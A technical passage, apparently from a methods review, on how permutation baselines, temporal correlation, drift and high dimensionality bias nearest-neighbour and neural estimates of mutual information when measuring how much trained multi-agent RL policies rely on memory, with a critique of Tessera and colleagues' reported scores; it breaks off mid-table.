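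A full shuffle of the actions tends to make the baseline too low with nearest-neighbour estimators. As the previous section explained, a reactive agent can get a positive score because its hidden state records the observation more exactly than the neighbourhood does. The exact observation doesn't help to predict shuffled actions, so this error disappears from the baseline but remains in the real estimate. In *Conditional independence testing based on a nearest-neighbor estimator of conditional mutual information*, Runge (2017) demonstrated the effect with 1,000 simulated Gaussian samples. Fully shuffled data gave lower values than truly conditionally independent data, which leads to more false positives.

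Counting can produce the opposite error. When individual screens repeat often but almost never with the same previous step, redrawing the actions raises the estimate of M₁ for any agent that responds to its screen. The agent then fails the Memory Lens test, no matter how much it also relies on memory.

Shuffling within episodes has another weakness, because it preserves differences between episodes. For example, if a T-maze agent always turns the way its stored cue indicates, and each episode has one corridor step and one junction step, its history-action relevance is 0.5 bits. After shuffling, an episode with a left cue still contains one left turn and no right turn, though the turn may now be in the corridor. The hidden state still indicates which turn the episode contains, so the shuffled data also give exactly 0.5 bits. The two values are equal for any corridor length, so on the raw scale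 the test would fail to detect an agent that depends entirely on memory.

Tessera and colleagues compare normalised scores, and on that comparison the T-maze agent would pass, with a real score of 1 against a shuffled score of 0.33. The scores differ because shuffling makes the observation useless for predicting the action, which raises the denominator, ℍ(A|O), from 0.5 to 1.5 bits. The same change can make a reactive agent pass. Suppose estimation error adds 0.05 bits to both the real and the shuffled score, and shuffling raises ℍ(A|O) from 0.2 to 1.5 bits. The normalised scores are then 0.25 and 0.03, so the agent would seem to depend clearly on memory, although the raw scores are the same.

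### Shuffling among similar observations

Runge's solution is to shuffle only among samples with similar values of the conditioning variable. For history-action relevance, this means exchanging actions between steps with similar observations:

1. For each step, list the few steps with the most similar observations, including the step itself.
2. Put each list in random order.
3. Go through the steps in random order, and give each one the action of the first step on its list whose action is still unused. If all have been used, reuse one.
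4. Estimate I(H;A|O) from the result.
5. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffled estimates that are at least as high as the real one.

The shuffled actions still fit the observations, but depend on the hidden state only through them. In the T-maze, all junction observations are the same, so the shuffle swaps turns only among junction steps. The baseline drops to about zero, which makes the real 0.5 bits easy to distinguish from it.

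Runge found that lists of about 5 to 10 steps work well. With only one to three, many steps keep their own action or get one from a nearly identical situation, so the shuffled data retain some of the real dependence and the test can miss it. Much longer lists have the same problem as the full shuffle. For the estimator, Runge suggests setting k to 10–20% of the sample size. That is far too large for measuring the amount of information, but in a test the systematic error also affects the baseline. A researcher may therefore want a smaller k for reporting the number of bits than for the test.

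A well-calibrated test at the 5% level should give false positives about 5% of the time. Runge's test, with lists of five, had false positive rates between 4.3% and 7.6% in three simulated examples of conditional independence with continuous data and 50 to 250 samples. In two examples with real dependence, it detected the dependence about 80% of the time with 50 samples and at least 98% of the time with 100.

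Runge did not design the test for discrete data, and it did worse there. In an example with binary variables, the false-positive rate was 6.7–8.4% with lists of five and 8.4–11.3% with lists of ten. If observations take only a few values, it's better to shuffle among steps with exactly the same observation.

Relationships that change rapidly are also difficult. When both variables followed a fast oscillation of the conditioning variable, Runge had to use very short lists to control false positives. A policy that switches abruptly, such as a robot that brakes at a set distance from a wall, could cause the same problem because steps on either side of the threshold have similar observations but different actions.

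Every shuffle also requires a new estimate, and Runge used 1,000 shuffles per test. The experiments used up to 2,000 samples and up to ten conditioning variables, and the other two variables were single numbers. A hidden state of 128 units is well outside this range. Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026) also warn in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* that such tests become worse at detecting real dependence as the number of conditioning variables grows. Their survey covers only independent samples, and the steps of a rollout are not independent.

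### Steps that are close in time

An agent's observation, hidden state and action often change little from one step to the next. The nearest neighbours of a step may then simply be the steps just before and after it. Suppose a hidden unit and a robot's torque both drift slowly, for unrelated reasons. In a recording of 1,000 steps, 30 steps have a similar hidden value to step i and 20 have a similar torque, so we would expect 0.6 steps to be similar in both. But the steps next to i in time are similar in both because so little time has passed. With k = 3, step i contributes

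ψ(3) + ψ(1000) − ψ(31) − ψ(21) = 1.39 nats

or 2 bits, although the two variables have nothing to do with each other. An ordinary shuffle doesn't reproduce this error, because it scatters neighbouring torques across the whole recording. The baseline is therefore too low.

The usual remedy is a Theiler window, which excludes neighbours that are close in time. *Unifying Pairwise Interactions in Complex Dynamics* (2022) recommends one for the KSG estimator. The exclusion should apply to both the search for the k-th neighbour and the neighbour counts. *Meteorology-driven Causal Nowcasting of Fugitive Landfill Emissions from Measured Coupling Timescales* (2026) does this when estimating conditional mutual information from readings taken every 15 minutes, excluding all neighbours within an hour. *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation* (2026) uses the same kind of window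 for recordings from neural networks.

A common way to choose the window is to measure how long a variable stays correlated with its own past. *Practical implementation of nonlinear time series methods* warns that this can be too short, because correlation captures only linear dependence, and advises choosing a generous window. For agents that start afresh in each rollout, one can exclude all neighbours from the same rollout. The remaining neighbours will be further away, so this requires many rollouts. Runge's local shuffle needs the same exclusion, because if the steps with the most similar observations are adjacent in time, exchanging their actions changes almost nothing.

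Thinning is a simpler method that keeps only every tenth or hundredth step, so that the samples are far enough apart to be nearly independent. It discards most of the data and can miss the steps that matter. For example, if the junction is always at step 52, a sample of every tenth step never includes it. Choosing one random step from each rollout avoids always missing the same steps, and the samples are independent as long as the rollouts are.

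### Bootstrap intervals

A permutation baseline tests whether there is any dependence. Researchers often report a bootstrap interval to show how precisely they have measured that dependence. They draw a new data set of the same size from the original one, with replacement, recalculate the estimate, and repeat this many times. The middle 95% of these estimates form the interval.

Resampling single steps to get a bootstrap confidence interval treats the steps as independent and usually makes the interval too narrow. Resampling whole rollouts keeps neighbouring steps together, but a rollout drawn twice produces exact copies at distance zero, which distorts nearest-neighbour estimates. One practical solution is to calculate each step's contribution to the estimate once, using all the data, and then resample whole rollouts with those contributions held fixed.

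Training runs of the same method can turn out very differently, and rollouts from one trained agent don't measure that variation. Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same kind of agent with 100 random seeds. The mutual information between its observation and action ranged from 0 to 0.918 bits, with 66 seeds above 0.6 bits and 16 below 0.3. An interval for a training method therefore has to come from resampling training runs.

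Tessera and colleagues trained ten runs per configuration and report 95% bootstrap intervals for their scores. These intervals do not correct for bias. If the estimator is 0.05 bits too high in every run, the interval can be narrow and lie entirely above zero even though the true value is zero.

### Behaviour that drifts

Shuffling also fails when behaviour changes over the course of a recording. Papadopoulos and Psannis tested this with pairs of agents from separate training runs, which never met and so could not influence each other. They estimated the transfer entropy between the agents' actions, which is the information that one agent's action gives about the other's next action beyond what the other's current action gives. They tested each pair's estimate against 200 shuffles at the 5% level. Over all 12,000 rounds of training, the test falsely indicated influence in 100% of 2,000 pairs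 in a social dilemma and 99.95% in a coordination game.

The cause was exploration. Like many learning agents, these acted randomly early in training and gradually stopped doing so. In the social dilemma, they cooperated often at first and almost never later. If one agent cooperates, the round is probably an early one, so the other agent is more likely to cooperate too. The pooled data therefore contain a real statistical dependence, but it arises because both agents change over training, not because one influences the other. Shuffling one agent's actions spreads its early cooperation over the whole run and removes the dependence, so the estimate from the real data is always clearly higher than the shuffled estimates.

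Papadopoulos and Psannis got the same result from random binary sequences with no agents. The test flagged every pair when the probability of a 1 fell over time, but 5.8% of pairs when it stayed constant at the same average. Giving each agent a different exploration schedule didn't help, and neither did shifting one agent's actions in time instead of shuffling them. Ordinary mutual information also failed, as did a nearest-neighbour estimator with continuous actions, which flagged 39 of 40 pairs.

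They compared three remedies. One is to drop the first 8,000 rounds, by which time exploration has reached its minimum. Another is to divide training into 32 blocks of time and shuffle actions only within each block. The last also shuffles within blocks but adds the block number to the conditioning variables. The false-positive rates were:

| Remedy | Social dilemma, one learner per run | Social dilemma, four learners | Coordination game, four learners |
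|---|---|---|---|
| Drop early rounds | 3.05% | 8.20% | 11.80% |
| Shuffle within blocks | 5.25% | 9.80% | 5.50% |
| Shuffle within blocks and condition on the block | 5.05% | 20.25% | 8.55% |

Papadopoulos and Psannis recommend shuffling within blocks, which discards no data. It was the only remedy with a false-positive rate close to 5% in the original setup of both games. It was also the most sensitive when they added a weak artificial link, in which one agent copied the other's previous action 4% of the time. It detected 82.5% of these links, compared with 58.0% when they also conditioned on the block and 48.5% when they dropped the early rounds. No remedy reached a 5% false-positive rate with four learners in the social dilemma. Shuffling within blocks also fails if behaviour changes quickly within a block. In a simulation of this, its false-positive rate rose to 31.75%.

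Measuring a fixed policy, as Tessera and colleagues do after training, avoids drift from learning. But behaviour can still change over an episode, as when a robot first searches for an object and then carries it. With many rollouts, a researcher can preserve this drift in every shuffled recording by swapping actions only between different rollouts at the same time step. Papadopoulos and Psannis tried a related method on their learning agents, comparing separate runs at the same round, and it flagged only 3 of 60 pairs.

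Controlling for time can also hide real memory. Suppose an agent has to stop after exactly ten steps in a corridor where every observation looks the same. It must keep count of its steps in its hidden state. At any given time step, all rollouts have the same count and the same action, so shuffling between them changes nothing. The test then detects no memory, even though the agent needs memory to do its task.

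## Why the estimates become unreliable in high dimensions

Nearest-neighbour estimators need recorded steps that lie close together. In a space with many dimensions, almost no steps do, even in a very long recording. The estimate is then usually near zero, however strong the true dependence is.

### How the hidden state sets the radius

A recurrent policy might control a single torque and have 128 hidden units, the size that Tessera and colleagues mostly used. For simplicity, we can assume that the units are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that the torque has the same distribution. Under the maximum norm, the distance between two hidden states is the largest difference in any one unit. With 128 units, at least one nearly always differs a lot, so two random states are typically about 3.9 apart. In a recording of 1,000 steps, even the third-nearest state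 to a given state is about 2.9 away.

The KSG estimator applies the same distance to the torque. Nearly all torques lie within 2.9 of any torque near the middle of the range, so almost every step counts as a neighbour in action space. With N = 1000 and k = 3, a typical step has n_h = 2 closer neighbours in hidden state and n_a = 990 in action. It contributes

ψ(3) + ψ(1000) − ψ(3) − ψ(991) = 0.009 nats

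or about 0.01 bits. The ψ(3) terms cancel because the hidden state alone determines which steps are nearest. The rest depends only on n_a, which is about 990 whether or not the torque has anything to do with the hidden state.

Steps with extreme torques have fewer neighbours in action space and contribute more, but not enough to matter. Let the torque be an exact copy of one hidden unit, so that the true mutual information is infinite. The probability p that a new hidden state falls within the radius is the product of 128 probabilities, one for each unit. Since ln p averages ψ(k) − ψ(N), each unit accounts for 1/128 of that on average. The estimate is therefore about

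[ψ(N) − ψ(k)] / 128 = 0.047 nats

or 0.07 bits. A weaker dependence cannot give a higher average. With a single hidden unit, the same formula gives 8.6 bits, the KSG estimator's usual maximum for this N and k, so the extra 127 units lower the maximum by a factor of 128. More data barely helps. A million steps would raise the estimate to 0.15 bits, and reaching 1 bit would take about 10³⁹ steps.

The estimates can also be unreliable when actions are discrete. If the agent turns left when one hidden unit is negative and right when it is positive, the true mutual information is 1 bit. Ross's method would give roughly 0.06 bits, because each hidden state's nearest neighbors are so far away that almost half of them have the opposite sign in that unit.

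A permutation test can still detect the dependence in these examples because the shuffled estimates scatter closely around zero, but the estimated number of bits is meaningless.

### Unequal errors for observation and memory

The error depends on the number of dimensions, and observations often have far fewer than hidden states. Suppose one agent's torque shares 1 bit with its observation, a single number, and another agent's torque shares 1 bit with one unit of its 128-unit hidden state. KSG gives about 1 bit for the first agent and at most 0.07 bits for the second. The second agent therefore seems to depend on its hidden state very weakly, although the true values are equal.

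Because the estimates become unreliable in high dimensions, it is risky to compare I(O;A) with I(H;A), which Tessera and colleagues plotted side by side in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*. Comparing the same quantity across two tasks is safer if the network and the observation format stay the same, although the number of dimensions the hidden state actually uses can still change between tasks.

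Comparisons between architectures have the same weakness. In the example with independent units, the highest possible estimate is 0.13 bits for 64 units and 0.03 bits for 256, so a larger network would seem to use its memory less. For feed-forward policies, Tessera and colleagues replace the hidden state with a window of past observations. If an observation contains ten numbers, a three-step window has 30 dimensions, while a recurrent policy's hidden state has 128. This difference in dimension could account for part of any difference between the two scores.

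History-action relevance, I(H;A|O), fails in a similar way. With one observed number and 128 hidden units, about 990 of 1,000 steps count as having a similar observation, and about 981 as having a similar observation and action. A typical step again contributes 0.009 nats. As explained earlier, a reactive agent can get a positive score at a smaller radius. Its memory score can therefore rise above zero and then fall back as dimensions are added, while the score of an agent that uses its memory falls towards zero.

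Mesner and Shalizi proved a related result for the conditioning variable, which here is the observation. Their estimate converges to zero as the observation gains components while the number of samples stays fixed. When the observations are camera images, the estimate can therefore be close to zero even if the agent uses its memory and the hidden state is small. The theorem assumes that the added components keep bringing new uncertainty, so it does not cover duplicates of existing components.

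### Intrinsic dimension

A hidden state with 128 units may vary in fewer than 128 independent ways. If 64 units copy one variable and the other 64 copy another, the largest difference between two states across all units is the same as across the two variables alone. The highest possible estimate in the torque example is then 8.6/2 = 4.3 bits instead of 0.07. The estimate depends far more on the number of independent directions in which the data vary, called the intrinsic dimension, than on the number of units.

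Trained networks lie somewhere between these extremes. A T-maze agent may need to represent only its cue and its position, but its units can also fluctuate in ways that don't affect its actions. These fluctuations have little effect on the estimate if they are much smaller than the distance between neighbouring states. Rescaling every unit to the same variance can enlarge them and so raise the intrinsic dimension of the data.

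Even a moderate intrinsic dimension requires a lot of data. If the joint density changes noticeably over a distance a, and each variable has a range of A, the data must cover about (A/a)^K small regions in K dimensions. With A/a = 4, five intrinsic dimensions of memory and one torque give 4⁶ = 4,096 regions, and each needs several samples. Ten dimensions of memory and one torque give 4.2 million. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) give this argument in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* and say that traditional methods usually break down at about ten dimensions in total.

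The researchers also tested KSG on data whose mutual information was known. They generated ten pairs of correlated Gaussian variables that shared 0.4 bits per pair, or 4 bits in total. Two fixed random neural networks, one for each side of the pairs, then turned each set of ten variables into 500 numbers. KSG estimates ranged from 1 to 2.8 bits, depending on k, and did not approach 4 bits when the researchers extrapolated to unlimited data. Ten intrinsic dimensions on each side were already too many for KSG, even with the 16,384 samples in the larger data set.

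Neural estimators, which train a network to recognise the dependence, could recover about 4 bits from the same data, but they also failed when the intrinsic dimension was high. With the 4 bits spread over 100 pairs, they recovered only part of the information even with about 100,000 samples, and with 500 pairs, the estimates stayed far below 4 bits. Abdelaleem and colleagues calculate that, for weak correlations, the number of samples needed just to detect a dependence grows with the square of the intrinsic dimension. An agent's memory would therefore be hard to measure with any of these methods if it were spread over many hidden directions.

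### Strong dependence

A strong dependence is difficult to measure even between two single numbers. Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables*, proved that KSG needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the true value. For two one-dimensional variables, an estimate within ε nats of the true value I requires at least

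N ≥ e^(−(k−1)/k) · e^(I−ε) + 1

With k = 3 and an allowed error of 0.1 nats, this is about 480 samples for 10 bits of mutual information and 490,000 for 20 bits. In simulations, the number actually needed grew at the same exponential rate but was higher.

The cause is again the assumption of constant density, which fails when the points lie in a narrow band. They do so, for example, when a torque follows a sensor reading with a random error of only a thousandth of the sensor's range, which gives a true mutual information of about 10 bits. The dependence is easy to detect in this case, but its size is hard to measure.

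The rotated-rectangle correction described earlier comes from this work. With 5,000 samples in two dimensions, it kept tracking the true value after KSG had reached its limit. The correction is hard to apply to large hidden states because five neighbours span at most five dimensions, so a box fitted to them in a 129-dimensional space has no volume.

A different estimator cannot remove the problem completely. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, considered any method that returns a lower bound and is right at least 99% of the time, whatever the data's distribution. They proved that with N ≥ 50 samples, the bound it returns is at most

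2 ln N + 5 nats

with a probability of at least 96%. The reason is related to the birthday problem. If a variable has a few times N² equally likely values, a sample of N will probably contain no repeats. A sample without repeats therefore cannot rule out that the variable has only that many values, in which case its entropy, and any mutual information with it, is not much more than 2 ln N.

For 1,000 samples the limit is 18.8 nats, or 27 bits. With 18 actions, the mutual information cannot exceed 4.2 bits, so the theorem hardly matters for discrete actions, but it does matter for policies with many precise continuous actions. The theorem applies only to guaranteed bounds, so an estimate without a guarantee can exceed the limit and still be correct.

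Numerical precision sets a more practical limit. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) points out that two Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.999999 share 6.56 nats, or 9.5 bits. At that correlation, an error of a millionth, roughly the precision of 32-bit floating-point numbers, changes the result substantially.

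### When the true value is infinite

Researchers often evaluate a robot policy using its average torque instead of a random sample, so the observation and hidden state determine the torque exactly. If the observation alone leaves a continuous range of torques possible, history-action relevance is infinite. If the observation determines the torque, history-action relevance is zero and observation-action relevance is infinite, provided the torque varies continuously. Researchers can then no longer use the true values to tell whether one agent uses its memory more than another.

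An estimator still returns ordinary-looking values, but they depend mainly on the length of the recording. For example, if the torque copies one of two independent observed numbers, KSG with k = 3 gives about 4.3 bits after 1,000 steps and 9.3 bits after a million.

Measuring the policy with its sampling noise switched on keeps the mutual information finite. Rounding the torque to a fixed number of levels also works, because it makes the torque a discrete action with finite entropy. With either method, the result depends on the chosen precision. When a torque follows its input closely, halving the noise adds about 1 bit. Scores for different agents are comparable only if the researcher uses the same precision for all of them, and the researcher should report that precision with the result.

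### Where nearest-neighbour methods still work best

Foresti and colleagues compared nearest-neighbour methods with two families of neural estimators on a wide range of data with known mutual information. No method was best on all of it. Nearest-neighbour methods were best for data with few dimensions, little mutual information and few samples, and they needed much less computing power. In tests with one to three dimensions per variable and true mutual information of up to 10 nats, they were more accurate than the neural estimators that train a network to tell real pairs from shuffled ones.

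KSG was most accurate with k = 1. On correlated Gaussian data, its average error was 1.80 nats with k = 1, 2.12 with k = 3 and 2.85 with k = 20. These averages include cases with very high mutual information, where systematic error dominates, so they do not show that k = 1 is best when the dependence is weak.

The benchmark also shows that KSG's performance depends heavily on how the data are represented. Foresti and colleagues paired photographs so that the two images in a pair shared a controlled amount of information about their class, such as "ship" or "frog". When a neural network reduced each photograph to 16 numbers, KSG's estimates were always within 0.01 nats of the true value. With 512 numbers per photograph, KSG did not finish within the time limit. Sixteen dimensions is more than KSG can usually handle, but the dependence here involves only ten classes, which probably made it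 much easier to estimate than a general 16-dimensional one.

An older nearest-neighbour method, which estimates each entropy separately, failed on the same 16 numbers. Its error always equalled the true value, as it would if it had returned zero every time. A researcher who did not know the true value could easily have concluded that the variables were independent.

### Compressing the hidden state first

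The most direct remedy is to reduce the number of dimensions before looking for neighbours. For a recurrent policy there is a way to do this without losing anything. The action depends on the updated hidden state only through the probabilities that the policy computes from it, so those probabilities can replace the hidden state:

I(H;A|O) = I(π(·|hₜ);A|O)

Replacing 128 units with the policy's action distribution leaves three numbers for an agent with four actions, because the fourth probability follows from the other three. For a single torque with Gaussian noise, it leaves two numbers, the mean and the standard deviation. This requires access to the policy's output, and the observation can still have too many dimensions for a reliable estimate.

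Other kinds of compression can discard information. By the data-processing inequality, a compressed hidden state cannot have a higher true history-action relevance than the original. Principal component analysis keeps the directions in which the data vary most, so it can discard a T-maze cue that the network stores in a direction with little variation. Choosing directions that predict the action avoids this, but the researcher should choose them on separate rollouts. Otherwise the compression can fit coincidences in the recording and make the estimate too high.

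Compressing the hidden state tends to hide an agent's reliance on memory, but compressing the observation can make the agent appear to rely on memory more than it does, as simplified screens can in Memory Lens.

### Neural estimators

MINE, short for mutual information neural estimation, trains a network T to give high scores to real pairs of hidden state and action and low scores to shuffled pairs. It relies on the inequality

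I(H;A) ≥ average of T over real pairs − ln(average of e^T over shuffled pairs)

The inequality holds for exact averages, but a few very rare pairs can dominate the second average. If they are missing from a finite sample, that average is too low and the estimate is too high. The network can also memorise its training data. In Abdelaleem and colleagues' tests of a more stable variant, the training estimate rose past the true value without any visible warning. The paper that introduced MINE claimed that a moderate number of samples guarantees an accurate result, but McAllester and Stratos found an error in the proof.

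MINE can also underestimate mutual information when its network doesn't learn the relevant features. In Foresti and colleagues' benchmark, its error on pairs of unprocessed images related by brightness grew from 0.08 nats at a true value of 1 to 2.30 at a true value of 5.

InfoNCE trains a network to pick the action that matches each hidden state from a batch of B recorded actions. The estimates are stable but can never exceed log B, because a perfect choice among B options provides no more information than that. With a batch of 128, the limit is 7 bits. The limit rarely matters for discrete actions, but if continuous variables share more information than this, InfoNCE will underestimate it.

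Both methods estimate ordinary mutual information. To get history-action relevance, a researcher can estimate I(O,H;A) and I(O;A) and subtract the second from the first. Even if both estimates are reliable lower bounds, their difference is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the relevance. Errors of up to 0.1 bits in either direction in each estimate can turn a true value of 0.05 bits into anything from −0.15 to 0.25 bits.

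Generative estimators learn a model of the data's distribution and calculate the information from the model. One of them, MINDE, uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise step by step. It has no built-in limit such as log B and did best in Foresti and colleagues' tests with many dimensions and high information. But when each variable had 64 dimensions and the true value was 128 nats, it estimated about 100 nats for Gaussian data and only 50 after each component was rescaled in a way that left the true value unchanged. With few samples, generative estimators tended to overestimate the information. One version of MINDE gave about 4 nats for compressed photographs that shared no information. In an agent, this error would look like heavy use of memory.

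Abdelaleem and colleagues ran several of these methods on their 500-dimensional data. LMI compresses each variable separately and then looks for neighbours, and GAN-DIME is another neural estimator that learns to distinguish real pairs from shuffled ones. The true value was 4 bits:

| Method | 256 samples | 16,384 samples |
|---|---|---|
| LMI | 0.65 | 1.6 |
| GAN-DIME | 1.14 | 3.51 |
| InfoNCE with Abdelaleem and colleagues' procedure | 4.1 | 3.7 |
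| MINDE, conditional version | failed | 131 |
| MINDE, joint version | failed | 412 |

Their procedure stops training when the estimate on held-out data is highest and reports the estimate on the training data at that point. It worked well here, though the estimate of 3.7 ± 0.1 bits for 16,384 samples is still three error bars below the true value.

*NMINE* (Eerikinharju, Tuononen and Hautamäki, 2026) uses neural networks to estimate a normalised score for continuous variables. On Gaussian data with one to eight dimensions and 5,000 samples, the method was more accurate than a KSG-based one. It combines three separately trained estimates, so the result can be too high or too low. It also divides by the entropy of a continuous variable, which depends on the unit of measurement.

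### Predicting the action with and without the hidden state

Perhaps the easiest alternative to interpret is to train two models of the agent's action, one that receives only the observation and one that also receives the hidden state. On fresh rollouts, the researcher records the loss of each model, which is the average of −log q for the actions the agent took. The difference estimates history-action relevance:

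I(H;A|O) ≈ loss of q(a|o) − loss of q(a|o,h)

This applies an idea that McAllester and Stratos recommend for ordinary mutual information. They estimate each entropy as the loss of a trained model and subtract one estimate from the other. In their experiments on artificial data, this was more accurate than existing neural lower bounds. The approach suits large hidden states because a model can learn to ignore irrelevant units, whereas a distance between states depends on all of them.

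Each loss is, on average, at least as high as the entropy it estimates, but the difference between the two losses can be too high or too low. In the one-cell T-maze, the correct losses are 0.5 and 0.235 bits, which gives a memory score of 0.265. If the observation-only model is poor, with a loss of 0.6, the score rises to 0.365. If the other model is poor, with a loss of 0.4, the score falls to 0.1.

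A reactive agent can also get a positive memory score. Its hidden state contains a processed version of the observation, which may be easier to learn from than the raw observation. With a camera image as input, the model that also sees the hidden state could predict the action better because the agent's network has already found the relevant object. Researchers can check for this by giving the observation-only model more capacity and more training data. If its loss keeps falling, the memory score is still too high.

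If the policy's saved action probabilities replace the second model, the score can be too high on average but not too low, as shown earlier. A value near zero is then good evidence that, given the observation, the agent's current action does not depend on its memory.

### Checks on a recording

The first check for a nearest-neighbour estimate uses the neighbour counts that the estimator has already computed. If n_a is close to N for most steps, the radius covers almost the whole range of actions and the estimate contains hardly any information. For history-action relevance, n_O should also be a small fraction of N when the observations are continuous.

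How quickly the radius shrinks as the recording grows gives a rough idea of the intrinsic dimension. When neighbours are close together, doubling the number of steps shrinks the radius by a factor of about 2^(1/d) in d dimensions. The radius halves in one dimension, but shrinks by only 7% in ten dimensions and 0.5% in 128.

Abdelaleem and colleagues recommend splitting the data into 2 equal parts, then 3, and so on up to 10, estimating the mutual information on each part, and plotting the results against the number of parts. If the points lie on a straight line, they extend it to estimate the value for unlimited data. If the line is curved, they report that no reliable estimate is possible. For an agent, each part should consist of whole rollouts.

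An estimate can pass this test and still be wrong. GAN-DIME's results for 16,384 samples lay close to a straight line that led to 3.51 bits instead of 4. For the torque that copies one of 128 hidden units, the true value is infinite, but halving the recording from 1,000 to 500 steps changes the estimate only from 0.07 to 0.06 bits, which looks like convergence.

A more demanding test plants a dependence of known size in the researcher's own data. For instance, the researcher can replace each recorded action with a label that shows whether a particular hidden unit is above or below its median. The hidden state completely determines this label, so the correct value of I(H;A) is 1 bit. If an estimator returns 0.06 bits, a low score for the agent's real actions is not evidence that they depend little on the hidden state. Repeating the test with different units shows whether the estimate depends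 on where the network stores the information.

The opposite test uses data whose true memory score is zero. The researcher trains a model to predict the action from the observation alone, draws new actions from it, and estimates history-action relevance with these in place of the real ones. Given the observation, the new actions are independent of the hidden state, so any consistently positive score is an error. If the actions are discrete and their probabilities were saved, the researcher can also compare the estimator's total I(O,H;A) with the exact value. An estimator that misses this total by half a bit cannot reliably measure a memory effect of a tenth of a bit.

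## What the measurements found in trained agents

Tessera and colleagues estimated both relevance measures for agents trained on 37 cooperative tasks, in which several agents act at the same time and share one reward. The tasks come from seven sets:

| Set | What the agents do | Tasks | Tasks where memory reliably raised the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | Move around a plane with landmarks, in some tasks while exchanging messages | 3 | 3 |
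| SMAX V1 | Fight battles modelled on the game StarCraft | 9 | 9 |
| SMAX V2 | Fight similar battles from random starting positions | 3 | 3 |
| MaBrax | Control different joints of one simulated robot | 5 | 1 |
| Hanabi | Play a card game in which players see only each other's cards | 1 | 0 |
| Overcooked V1 | Cook together in a kitchen they can observe completely | 5 | 0 |
| Overcooked V2 | Cook together with some information hidden | 11 | 0 |

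The researchers trained the agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps and uses a second network, the critic, to estimate future reward during training. In independent PPO (IPPO), each agent has its own critic. In multi-agent PPO (MAPPO), the critic also receives information about the rest of the team. The researchers trained feed-forward and recurrent policies with both versions, using ten random seeds for each. They did not use MAPPO in Overcooked V1, where every agent already observes the full state. After training, they recorded rollouts and applied nearest-neighbour estimators, including KSG.

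To test whether memory helped, the study paired recurrent and feed-forward runs with the same seed and compared their returns using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which accounts for both how often one side wins and by how much. Memory gave a significant advantage in 16 tasks. If memory never helped, about two of the 37 tests would still pass at the 5% level, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the result.

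History-action relevance, by contrast, exceeded its shuffled baseline in all 37 tasks. Tessera and colleagues suggest that many policies track past information that offers no advantage over the current observation. This is plausible, since nothing in training stops a recurrent policy from using redundant memory. But the same pattern would appear if the estimates were too high.

The paper also measures coordination. A teammate's private information helped predict an agent's action in 26 tasks, agents' simultaneous actions depended on each other in 24, and one agent's past helped predict another's current action in 30.

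### Memory scores for policies without memory

The detailed results include history-action relevance for the feed-forward policies. Since its true value is zero for these policies, their scores show how large the estimation error can be. The Overcooked rows below are averages of the published normalised scores:

| Task | Algorithm | Feed-forward (true value 0) | Recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked V1, 5 layouts | IPPO | 0.14 | 0.12 |
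| Overcooked V2, 11 layouts | IPPO | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Overcooked V2, 11 layouts | MAPPO | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Hanabi | IPPO | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Hanabi | MAPPO | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| SMAX V2, 5 units | IPPO | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| MaBrax, four-legged robot | IPPO | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| MaBrax, four-legged robot | MAPPO | 0.31 | 0.01 |

Feed-forward policies often score as high as recurrent ones, and sometimes much higher. On the SMAX map 3s5z, feed-forward IPPO scores 0.07 and recurrent MAPPO scores 0.05. Feed-forward policies also score higher on four of the five Overcooked V1 layouts and in all eight MaBrax comparisons where both scores are defined.

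Tessera and colleagues do not use the feed-forward scores as a control, but the conclusion follows from their definitions as long as each score describes a single trained policy, as it does when they analyse each run separately. (In rollouts pooled from several policies, past observations could reveal which policy was acting, and the true value could be positive.) The errors are therefore as large as many of the scores they attribute to memory.

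The most likely cause, as described earlier, is that the past gives a more exact record of the current observation when neighbourhoods are wide. In MaBrax, the window of past observations that replaces the hidden state contains joint angles and velocities from a moment ago, which closely constrain the current ones. The recurrent scores there may instead be too low, because a hidden state of 128 units has too many dimensions for the estimator. The two kinds of score have different errors, so subtracting one from the other would not give a corrected value.

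Normalising makes the errors look larger. On the Overcooked V1 layout "coordination ring", the feed-forward policy has an observation-action relevance of 0.74, which leaves 26% of the action's entropy unexplained. Its memory score of 0.17 is a share of that 26%, or about 4% of the action's total entropy.

Some results suggest real dependence on memory. With MAPPO, the recurrent score is higher than the feed-forward one on all 11 Overcooked V2 layouts. On the SMAX map 5m_vs_6m, recurrent MAPPO scores 0.09 and feed-forward IPPO 0.03. But with IPPO, the recurrent score is higher on only three of the Overcooked V2 layouts and lower on six. The Hanabi scores of 0.04 and 0.05 are also close to the 0.043 for random data in the PyPI example.

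Observation-action relevance also has problems in MaBrax, where actions are continuous. Several policies score 1.00 with a confidence interval from 1.00 to 1.00, which suggests that the software limits the ratio to 1. For the humanoid robot, feed-forward IPPO scores 0.00. Taken literally, this would mean that the policy ignores its observations, its only input. These values could come from dividing by the entropy of a continuous action or from searching for neighbours among high-dimensional observations.

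Tessera and colleagues advise caution with borderline cases because their estimators are biased. They describe the measures as diagnostic tools, not "hard pass/fail filters", and rely on the shuffled baselines to account for the bias. The published table marks the scores that exceed their baselines but omits the baseline values, so readers cannot see how far above the baselines the scores are. As explained earlier, the baselines may also be too low.

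### Memory scores and gains in return

The three MPE tasks show how the scores relate to what an agent can observe. In Simple Reference, two agents each see the other's goal and can describe it in a ten-component message. In Speaker-Listener, a stationary speaker sees the goal and uses a three-component message to guide a listener. In Simple Spread, the agents must cover different landmarks without communicating.

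| Task | Normalised history-action relevance, recurrent MAPPO | Median gain in return from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Reference | 0.06–0.07 | 6.50 |
| Speaker-Listener | about 0.10 | 14.84 |
| Simple Spread | highest of the three | 2.50 |

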